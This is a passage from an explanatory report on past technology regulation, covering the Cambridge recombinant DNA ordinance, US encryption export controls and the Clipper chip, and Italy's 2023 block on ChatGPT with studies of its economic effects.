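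His appointees included a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a nun who worked with a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor and a member of a neighbourhood committee. Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist at Tufts University who later wrote a history of the controversy, also served. None of the members was a research biologist. Science for the People counted nine appointees, while later accounts describe a working board of seven.

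Sullivan asked the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board a narrow question, whether P3 research could harm public health in the city. Members received the NIH guidelines and material from both sides. They could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. They met twice a week for about four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation.

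The board ran its meetings like a court and, as Scheffler notes, wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". That standard was demanding but, unlike Vellucci's guarantee, could be met with evidence. The members decided unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. They reported that they had never considered whether the universities would lose money or staff under a ban, a question they thought scientists would have found hard to ignore.

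The council passed most of the recommendations into law by nine votes to none in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to everyone in the city, however they paid for their research. Its main requirements were these:

- Every institution had to write a safety manual, train its laboratory staff and include a technician and an outside community member on its safety committee.
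- P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least EK2, and anything the NIH considered riskier than that combination was illegal.
- Institutions had to check that their bacterial strains were pure, test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to monitor whether bacteria survived in workers' guts.
- They had to investigate and report unusual illnesses among workers.
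- A new city biohazards committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

Under the ordinance, if the NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve the change.

Both opponents and supporters of the research respected the result. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed it, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had "exercised sober judgement", and Matthew Meselson, the supporter who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department, was also impressed. The affair had started much like an availability cascade, with a vivid film, an alarming headline and a mayor who had something to gain. Kuran and Sunstein would shield such decisions from public pressure and give more weight to expert review. Cambridge instead gave ordinary residents enough time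 and material to question the experts, and the residents reached nearly the same conclusion as the NIH.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. The proposals ranged from licences for researchers and laboratories to a complete halt pending a risk assessment. They were responding to a gap in the federal guidelines, which did not bind private companies. Senator Edward Kennedy asked the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, whether companies were taking adequate precautions. Fredrickson thought it "very probable" but conceded that he did not know.

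Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill that September. Two major bills passed committee, one in each chamber, but neither reached a floor vote. A modest 1980 bill, which would only have required people not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, also died. Distillations attributes the bills' failure largely to lobbying by scientists, several of them organizers of Asilomar. The scientists also had new evidence to offer, and the prospect of bacteria that made insulin gave legislators a reason to want the research to continue. Some local and state governments did pass laws. Cambridge Day, in a fiftieth-anniversary article of June 2026, counts eight other cities and two states.

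### How the guidelines loosened

By 1978 officials had concluded that the original guidelines were unnecessarily restrictive and that they needed a regular procedure for changing them. Under the version that took effect that December, anyone could propose a change. The proposal had to appear in the *Federal Register* at least 30 days before the advisory committee met, the committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director decided. The government also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

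According to Johnson, in January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of Washington. It lowered more requirements in November 1980 and exempted most K-12 work in July 1981. In April 1981, the NIH's advisory committee discussed a proposal by two scientists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, to go further and make the guidelines a voluntary code. In February 1982, the committee voted 17–3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

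Officials based the relaxation on three kinds of evidence. Researchers had bred the weakened strains that Asilomar called for, which died in sunlight, detergent or human bile. They had also tried some of the supposedly risky experiments in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, with reassuring results. And years of work had caused no known harm. This last kind of evidence is the weakest, since a rare accident might not have happened yet, and *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) still called the risks hypothetical. But officials sensibly loosened the rules first for the strain they knew best.

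Politics may also have helped loosen the rules. Scheffler connects this to the Reagan administration's enthusiasm for deregulation. That could explain some of the changes of 1981 and 1982, but the NIH had already loosened the rules three times before Reagan took office.

### A costly mistake, or caution that earned trust

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but opposed the moratorium by the time of Asilomar and later considered the alarm a harmful mistake. His view has considerable merit. The feared organisms never appeared, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant research in the fifty years since. The scientists may also have created the suspicion they then spent years fighting. Bob Neer, who later helped write Cambridge's rules for companies, told the outlet that residents took the scientists' willingness to stop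 as an admission of guilt: "Where there's smoke, there's fire."

Berg thought the moratorium was worthwhile because, although it briefly slowed research, the common rules that followed helped scientists proceed safely and calmed the public. Events in Cambridge partly support this view. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call the city's ordinance the most restrictive in the United States and argue that it unexpectedly anchored the biotechnology industry there. The Harvard Crimson reported that in 1981 the council extended its rules to commercial manufacturing and made companies share the cost of enforcement, with only Vellucci voting against. One of those companies, Biogen, stayed even after a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in 1982 and the company's president had to take samples from the sewers. According to Scheffler, companies and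 their lenders wanted assurance that a town would not suddenly turn against them, and clear rules provided it. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city.

Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of those companies under almost any rules, so the ordinance deserves only part of the credit. Watson's judgment seems too harsh on the moratorium, which lasted about seven months and covered two types of experiment. His complaint fits the 1976 guidelines better, since they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and had no major revision for two and a half years. Harvard never used the contested P3 space for recombinant work. By the time it was ready, the guidelines no longer required such a laboratory, and the university turned it into offices.

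### What Asilomar left out

Historians returned to the Asilomar meeting around its fiftieth anniversary in 2025, and several focused less on whether the scientists had overestimated the danger of accidents than on what they had declined to discuss. Some of this criticism was older, as Botelho notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (2019), because scholars had long considered Asilomar insular.

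Science for the People sent an open letter to the meeting demanding public participation, but none of its members attended. Sydney Brenner, an organizer, said that most participants "just read and threw away" the letter. Scheffler argues that the public still participated through local governments. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed rules on recombinant DNA.

The debate dealt with ethics less well than with laboratory safety. Many Americans saw gene splicing as a step toward engineering human beings, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, protesters held up a banner quoting Hitler on creating a perfect race. Wald observed there that people turned to laboratory safety "with relief" because it was a more manageable subject. The Cambridge board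 also focused on safety and declared the philosophical questions outside its remit, which probably helped its members agree.

Baltimore told the participants at Asilomar that recombinant DNA was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting would not deal with weapons. Cobb reports that one working group had wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use of altered microbes. The organizers left this out because some participants saw any permanent ban on experiments as a threat to free inquiry. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the early days, told the Crimson that the fear was both overblown and "under blown", since almost everyone worried about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

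A stronger statement probably would not have changed much. The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits the development of such weapons, came into force a month after Asilomar. In 1982 the NIH committee cited it when declining to add a weapons clause to the guidelines. The Soviet Union had signed the convention, but before Asilomar it had begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

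## Cryptography: the US attempt to control software, 1977 to 2000

Unlike the biologists who asked for limits on their own research in 1974, American cryptographers wanted none. The pressure for secrecy came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. From 1977 the agency tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, first by restraining researchers and later mainly through export law. The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000. The NSA probably understood encryption better than anyone who opposed it, whereas bad technology policy often comes from officials who do not understand the technology.

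### What public-key cryptography changed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver needed the same key and had to share it beforehand by a safe route, such as a courier. This worked for governments but not for strangers doing business over a computer network.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around the problem. Each person has a public key and a private key, as Bomgardner explains in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical version, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. They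 offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and received 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who spoke to both sides for Stanford's magazine.

British government cryptographers had already found the same methods in secret, and the NSA considered them classified. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt systems it could not break, and that public discussion would alert them to weaknesses in equipment they already used.

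But the agency also had reason to want good civilian encryption, because it had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of American officials and defence companies. It therefore helped IBM with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published method for government and business. According to the NSA's declassified internal history, the agency strengthened the method against every attack except trying all the keys, then asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, publicly called the charge that the agency had weakened the standard "totally false", which was misleading at best.

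### Warnings and secrecy orders

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers, received a letter warning that articles on encryption might break the arms export regulations. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only a home address, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman in court, but warned that "we can't go to jail for you". The university would have found it harder to protect Hellman's students than Hellman, so he presented their work at a conference that October while they stood beside him, and nobody was prosecuted.

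A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone. The NSA's history only partly supports this. Meyer had already promoted the idea inside the agency, which "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public" and was considering several methods.

Since 1951, a law has allowed the Patent Office to forbid inventors to disclose an invention that might harm national security. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two such orders. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office threatened him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone but federal agents how it worked. The order included no reason, end date or means of appeal.

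The other order covered a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and two partners in Seattle planned to sell. Two NSA directorates opposed secrecy, according to a declassified agency paper quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, said that the scrambler used well-known techniques and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The Operations directorate disagreed, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". An Army reviewer had also advised against the order, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 after protests, and Nicolai's in October, a month after the inventors took their story to the journal *Science*.

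Inman also sought a new law similar to the atomic secrecy clause of 1946. It would have let a federal board restrict cryptographic information for up to five years, and violators could have faced up to five years in prison. Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over technology, and the draft never became law.

### Voluntary review of research papers

After these failures Inman negotiated. He visited the University of California at Berkeley and recalled that an hour's "dialogue of the deaf" passed before someone asked the faculty to suppose that he was telling the truth. Further talks led to a nine-member study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could request changes,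 and an author who objected could go to a committee on which the agency's nominees were a minority, but authors would not have to comply.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. The system lasted about a decade, until too many people were using cryptography for the reviews to work.

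The review required few resources, and officials could have abandoned it at any time. But it depended on a field of a few dozen researchers who were willing to cooperate, and the NSA reasonably worried that it might miss an important paper. The agency had reviewed a grant proposal from Rivest before he helped invent RSA, and had returned it without comment because the wording was too general to reveal the threat.

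### Encryption as a munition

Export law gave the government much more power over companies. Encryption products were on the US Munitions List, along with weapons, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence from the State Department. The department could take as long as it liked, and the courts could not review its decisions. Americans could still make, buy and use any encryption within the United States.

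In 1992 officials and the software industry agreed that companies could export mass-market programs under lighter rules if the programs' keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and described it as probably a political compromise. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without public comment. Officials let banking products use keys of any length.

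A law for physical weapons was a poor fit for software. In 1994 officials ruled that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but that the same programs on a computer disk needed an arms licence.

The limit also affected Americans. Netscape sold a web browser with strong encryption in boxes, but offered only a version with weak encryption for download, since foreigners could download it too. Most Americans chose the download because it was easier. Other companies made only a weak version of their products, because about half of their sales were abroad and selling two versions was expensive.

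### How weak a 40-bit key was

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit system has 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit system has 2¹²⁸, which is 2⁸⁸ (about 310 trillion trillion) times as many.

In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed the computer would take the following times to try every key:

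| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2,700 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

An attacker can cut these times proportionally by using more machines. As early as 1976, critics argued that about $9 million would be enough to break the 56-bit standard, but no realistic number of machines would help against a 128-bit key. The 40-bit limit was meant to let the NSA read foreign messages, but it left products with little protection even against amateurs. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to recover a made-up customer's details from a Netscape order form.

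### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. According to Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and AT&T agreed to use it in return for government purchase orders. The White House announced the plan on 16 April 1993 as a "voluntary program" (quoted in ACM, 1994).

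Clipper used a secret NSA encryption method with 80-bit keys, and companies could export it freely. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own permanent key. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, two government agencies each held part of the permanent key. Police with a wiretap could identify the chip from the field, get both parts from the agencies, decrypt the key for the call and listen.

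Police access depended on users sending a genuine field, so the receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the field passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a related device that the NSA had given him and found that the check was too weak. With a modest amount of computing, a user could produce a field that the other chip would accept but that was useless to the police. The user would then have strong encryption designed by the NSA without giving the government access. The flaw did not help anyone eavesdrop on other people's calls.

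The US standards agency replied that Clipper had met its basic aim and was still the only technology that provided strong security while allowing lawful wiretaps (NIST 1994). That was true for people who used the chip as designed, but criminals had the strongest reason not to use it that way.

Blaze believes that Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, and he seems right. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted spies, and AT&T's device cost more than $1,000 at a time when software could encrypt messages almost for free. No other company made a full product with the chip. The government tried again under the name "key recovery". From the end of 1996, a company could export 56-bit products without key recovery only if it submitted a plan to develop products with it, as the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains.

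### Why the government gave way

The National Research Council's study weakened the government's usual argument that critics would agree with it if they could see classified information. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances, and they concluded that the debate did not depend on such information. The committee recommended that Congress leave domestic encryption alone and that officials relax export controls in stages, beginning with 56-bit products, but not that they abolish the controls.

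Foreign competition was a weaker argument against export controls in 1996 than companies claimed. One firm had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but many of the foreign ones were poor. A British product accepted keys one character long, and a government study had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The committee worried more that controls might help serious rivals to grow in the future. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reported that development had since spread to more countries.

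The NSA also changed in the mid-1990s, when it began to help companies secure their networks instead of delaying them, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). The paper attributes the change to new communications technology and to the Defense Department's changed mission after the Cold War.

The controls also faced a constitutional challenge. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student, and sued over the rule requiring a licence to publish it. In 1996 a federal district court in California held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. It then struck down the State Department's rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. President Clinton moved regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department that December, and in 1997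 the court ruled against Commerce's rules as well. The court's injunction had no effect while the government appealed, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations*.

In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Bernstein by two votes to one. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, one of the two judges in the majority conceded that source code also controls computers, a function the First Amendment does not protect. On 30 September the court withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government announced looser rules before the rehearing could take place. The withdrawn opinion is not a precedent, and the California district court's rulings do not bind other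 courts, although people often cite the case as proof that code is speech in American law. A district court in Ohio had upheld the Commerce rules in 1998.

Officials announced the new policy on 16 September 1999, two weeks before the court withdrew the opinion. They had just lost before the panel, and committees in both houses of Congress had approved encryption bills that year, although the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records no further action on them. All of these pressures favored looser export controls, but it is hard to say which mattered most.

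The rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect in January 2000 and allowed exports of encryption of any strength to individuals, companies and other non-government users abroad. Companies still had to submit products for review before selling them and report some sales afterward, and officials kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) added that foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States. The government would apply the same kind of restriction on foreign nationals to Anthropic's AI models in 2026.

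### The flaws of 2015

Many web servers and browsers still supported the weak export versions fifteen years after the rules requiring them had ended, although almost nobody used them on purpose. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker between a user and a website force both computers to use "export-grade" keys and then break them. Bassill (2015) explains in a blog post that FREAK affected RSA and Logjam affected the method Diffie and Hellman had invented.

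The export rules had limited these public-key systems to 512 bits. Their keys are much longer than those of ordinary encryption because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did the slow part of the Logjam calculation in advance for one widely shared number, and could then break individual connections quickly. That calculation exposed about 80% of the servers that still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman keys.

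Programmers share the blame, since they could have removed the old options after 2000. But the officials who set the limit in 1992 could not have estimated this harm, which continued after the policy ended. In a talk on the research, Bhargavan warned that obsolete cryptography "can bite you decades later".

### Whether the controls bought useful time

The government stood to lose real intelligence as encryption spread. Inman argued in 1979 that the NSA would not intercept communications unless it sometimes broke codes, and the National Research Council accepted that wider use of encryption would damage intelligence gathering and some criminal investigations. Senior intelligence officials hoped to delay the spread of encryption, though they did not expect to stop it. The council's committee agreed that keeping some controls would "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

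The committee also concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad to a "nontrivial" degree. They did not stop major powers, which built their own systems. But most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and much of that software was American. A foreign official who would never have installed a separate encryption program might well have used strong encryption built into an email program. Weakening the standard product therefore helped the NSA, even though determined users could find stronger encryption elsewhere.

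Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much intelligence the controls saved. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that encryption spread more slowly than he had expected and that it harmed national security less than he had feared. The controls may be part of the reason for the slow spread, so his remarks don't prove that the alarm was exaggerated. The committee could not separate the effect of the controls from that of a general lack of interest in security, which was just as common in the United States.

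Blaze offers better evidence from the years after 2000. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 legal wiretaps that the government reported for 2010, and it never prevented them from recovering the evidence. They had learned to obtain messages from the computers at either end. These figures cover American police, not foreign intelligence, so they are more relevant to the case for Clipper than to the case for export controls.

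A temporary delay was defensible while few companies needed encryption. By the mid-1990s, the delay was doing too much harm, because people were sending card numbers over the internet and a student could break the 40-bit keys that were permitted. The government should have raised the limit much sooner.

### An expert agency with a narrow goal

The NSA understood encryption well. Its staff improved DES, immediately recognized what Diffie and Hellman had done, and gave sound advice against the order on Nicolai's scrambler. Some of them also understood the best argument against the policy, which was that securing American communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's. That argument had persuaded the agency to help with DES.

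In 1977, Inman did not understand who would need encryption. He knew of two kinds of customer, governments and drug dealers, and was puzzled that young academics cared about the subject. He learned that commercial computers would need protection only by visiting California and asking. Besides asking the agency's experts how strong a system was, he could have asked a bank or a software company what losses weak systems would cause.

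Those people had little say in the decisions. In November 1977 President Carter gave the Commerce Department responsibility for civilian encryption, and the NSA fought the change for years. The study group that designed the voluntary review had no security clearances, so it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Most civilian cryptographers learned about Clipper from a newspaper. The NSA's main successes came from reading other people's messages, so it gave those successes great weight, and nobody with equal power represented the users.

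The outsiders had their own interests. Software companies wanted foreign sales, and Hellman later admitted that during the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of trying to work out what was right. But the National Research Council's committee, a broader group with access to the same secrets, reached a policy milder than the NSA's and more cautious than the industry's.

Inman eventually came close to Hellman's view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the choice again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs.

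## Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI could not offer its chatbot ChatGPT there without processing such data, so it cut off Italian users the next day. It restored access on 28 April. The Garante wanted OpenAI to obey European privacy law and did not object to people using ChatGPT. Because the block was sudden and covered a single country, economists could compare Italy with its neighbours to measure the effects of losing an AI system overnight.

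### An emergency order from one official

ChatGPT had been public for less than four months when, on 20 March, it leaked data. For nine hours, according to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a study of the block's economic effects, a fault gave users access to other people's chat histories and personal information. Press reports of the leak prompted the Garante to investigate. As Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, it quickly reached four findings:

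- OpenAI had not told people, whether or not they used ChatGPT, that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and European law requires personal data to be accurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13, so young children could receive unsuitable answers.

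The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante's internal rules allow its president to act alone when a matter is too urgent to convene the other members, who must then ratify the decision within about a month. They ratified this order on 8 April. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

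The president did not explain why the case was too urgent for a meeting of four people. OpenAI had already fixed the leak, and the other failings dated from ChatGPT's launch. But some of the findings were easy to check, since anyone could open the website and see that it did not ask users' ages. The finding on legal basis was much more debatable, because it concerned how an existing law applied to a new technology. The order was therefore only partly reactive.

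### The nine conditions

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and the two spoke by video two days later. Meanwhile Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, complained publicly that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend the restriction once OpenAI had met the seven due by the end of the month. The table groups the conditions by subject.

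| Subject | What OpenAI had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Publish a notice on how it used personal data for training, and show users a privacy notice before they registered | 30 April |
| Legal basis | Stop citing its contract with users as the reason it could train on their data, and cite consent or "legitimate interest" instead | 30 April |
| Objections | Give users and non-users online tools to object to the use of their data | 30 April |
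| Errors | Correct false statements about people on request, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible | 30 April |
| Children | Ask everyone in Italy their age and turn away minors | 30 April |
| Public campaign | Tell Italians through radio, television, newspapers and the internet that it had probably collected their data | 15 May |
| Age verification | Submit a plan for a stronger system to exclude children under 13, and teenagers without parental consent | Plan by 31 May, in use from 30 September |

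Legitimate interest is a legal ground under the GDPR that lets an organization use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

OpenAI met the first deadline two days early. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), it published a page explaining to users and non-users what personal data it used for training. It also gave users some rights to opt out. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI also made some of the new information available outside Europe, so one national regulator's order had a small effect on the service elsewhere.

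The hardest problems remained unsolved. The new age check relied on the age users typed in. The condition on errors shows officials understood that a language model can't be edited like a database, but removing a person's data from a trained model is also very difficult. Most importantly, the Garante did not decide whether OpenAI could lawfully train on personal data from the web. It let the company choose a justification for training on users' data and reserved the right to examine that choice later.

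### The fine and the Court of Rome

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment of the Court of Rome on OpenAI's appeal, lists the alleged violations. OpenAI was accused of not notifying the Garante of the leak, not showing that it had identified a legal basis before it began training, providing inadequate privacy information and age checks, and not running the publicity campaign the Garante ordered in 2023. The authority said in *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024) that it had taken the company's cooperation into account in setting the fine.

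The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU office in one member country answers chiefly to that country's regulator when its data processing affects people in several others. Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish office on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened its case but before it reached a decision. The Garante had sent Ireland only the violations it considered still in progress, and the court held that it should have sent everything.

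The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Its reasoning also gives no grounds to doubt the 2023 block, because OpenAI had no recognized European office then and each country's regulator could act on its own territory.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary by legal scholars, calls this the only GDPR fine imposed over the launch of a generative AI system, and finds the judgment unpersuasive. Ireland's authority over the company comes from the company's office there, so it may not cover violations that ended before the office existed. In that case, a company could launch a product throughout Europe, break the law, and escape punishment by opening an office before any regulator finished its work. The scholars suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

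At the start of 2025, the Garante again used its power to restrict the processing of Italian users' data, this time against the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek, which had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante, 2026). DeepSeek has no office in the EU, so about a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately. Such an order is less effective against DeepSeek than against OpenAI, because DeepSeek publishes its model weights and anyone in Italy can run a copy without sending data to the company.

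### What happened to programmers' work

In April 2023, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block. The study covered more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The 50% figure is now out of date, and it counted only releases, meaning finished versions of a program, by users who listed an employer or other organization. About 2.4% of users published a release on a given day. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

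The same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They measured how users' work changed between Monday to Thursday of the week before the block and the same four days of the week after it, then compared the change in Italy with the change in the other countries. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average level and the second is the estimated effect of the block, in percentage points.

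| Users | Chance of doing any productive work that day | Chance of closing an issue (a reported fault or task) | Acceptance rate for proposed code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1%, +0.6 (not significant) | 1.4%, −0.5 | 3.6%, +0.5 (not significant) |
| Less experienced | 23.4%, +1.9 | 0.9%, −0.2 (not significant) | 2.6%, +1.2 |
| Experienced | 22.9%, −0.8 (not significant) | 2.0%, −0.8 | 4.7%, −0.3 (not significant) |

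Across all users, the margin of error for the change in productive work runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, so a large drop is unlikely. Less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly better without ChatGPT. After Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for multiple comparisons, the rise in this group's accepted changes remained clearly significant, but the evidence for the other effects in the table weakened.

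Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code that took a long time to repair. Another research team had found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. But Kreitmeir and Raschky could not see who was using ChatGPT, and they admit that it may simply have been a distraction. They also looked only at public projects and used a crude measure of experience, counting anyone who joined GitHub before 2017 as experienced.

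The programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's chatbot Bard as an alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that Google did not launch it in the EU until July.

### How many people evaded the block

OpenAI identified Italian users by their internet addresses. A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's location by sending traffic through another country, and Tor, a free anonymity network, can do the same. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with an estimate, based on other EU countries, of what would have happened without the block. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's index, where 100 is the peak for the period, and over that week they averaged about 21 points above the estimate. The number of people using Tor through unlisted entry points,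 which are harder for websites to detect, rose by around 9%.

These figures show that many Italians looked for a way around the block, but not how many found one. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, and searches had almost returned to normal by the end of the week, because people had either succeeded or given up. Many employers forbid VPNs on office computers, so the block was probably much weaker for a student at home than for a bank employee.

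### The fall in exposed firms' share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues measured listed companies' exposure to generative AI by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or improve, then compared Italian firms with European firms of similar size and profitability in the same industry. Highly exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their value over the four weeks relative to less exposed ones. Smaller and newer firms suffered more.

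The 9% is a difference between groups of firms, and the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. Four weeks without ChatGPT cannot explain a difference that large. A share price reflects many years of expected profits, so if a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing four weeks' profit should reduce its value by only about half a per cent. Investors must have feared longer restrictions, or something else was depressing these shares. The prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits either explanation. Bertomeu and colleagues prefer the first and suggest that the block damaged confidence in the future of such firms in Italy.

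The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts, and its abstract no longer mentions the 9%. Tools that detect AI-written text suggest that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firm. Forecasts also became less accurate. This comparison is more convincing evidence than the share prices, because both groups of analysts were studying the same company and only one had lost ChatGPT.

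### Losing a more capable model in 2026

The Italian studies are a poor guide to how much harm Anthropic's customers suffered when they lost Fable 5 for 18 days in 2026. The ChatGPT of early 2023 made so many mistakes that some programmers may have worked better without it. Losing a model that writes reliable code should do more harm, particularly to a company that has built the model into its own products and cannot simply go back to doing the work by hand.

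Customers in 2026 also had more good rival models to turn to than Italians did in 2023, which could make their loss smaller. But Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere, so they couldn't use a VPN to reach it, which could make the loss larger. The main study of programmers covers only four working days, too short to show whether people adapt or delays build up.

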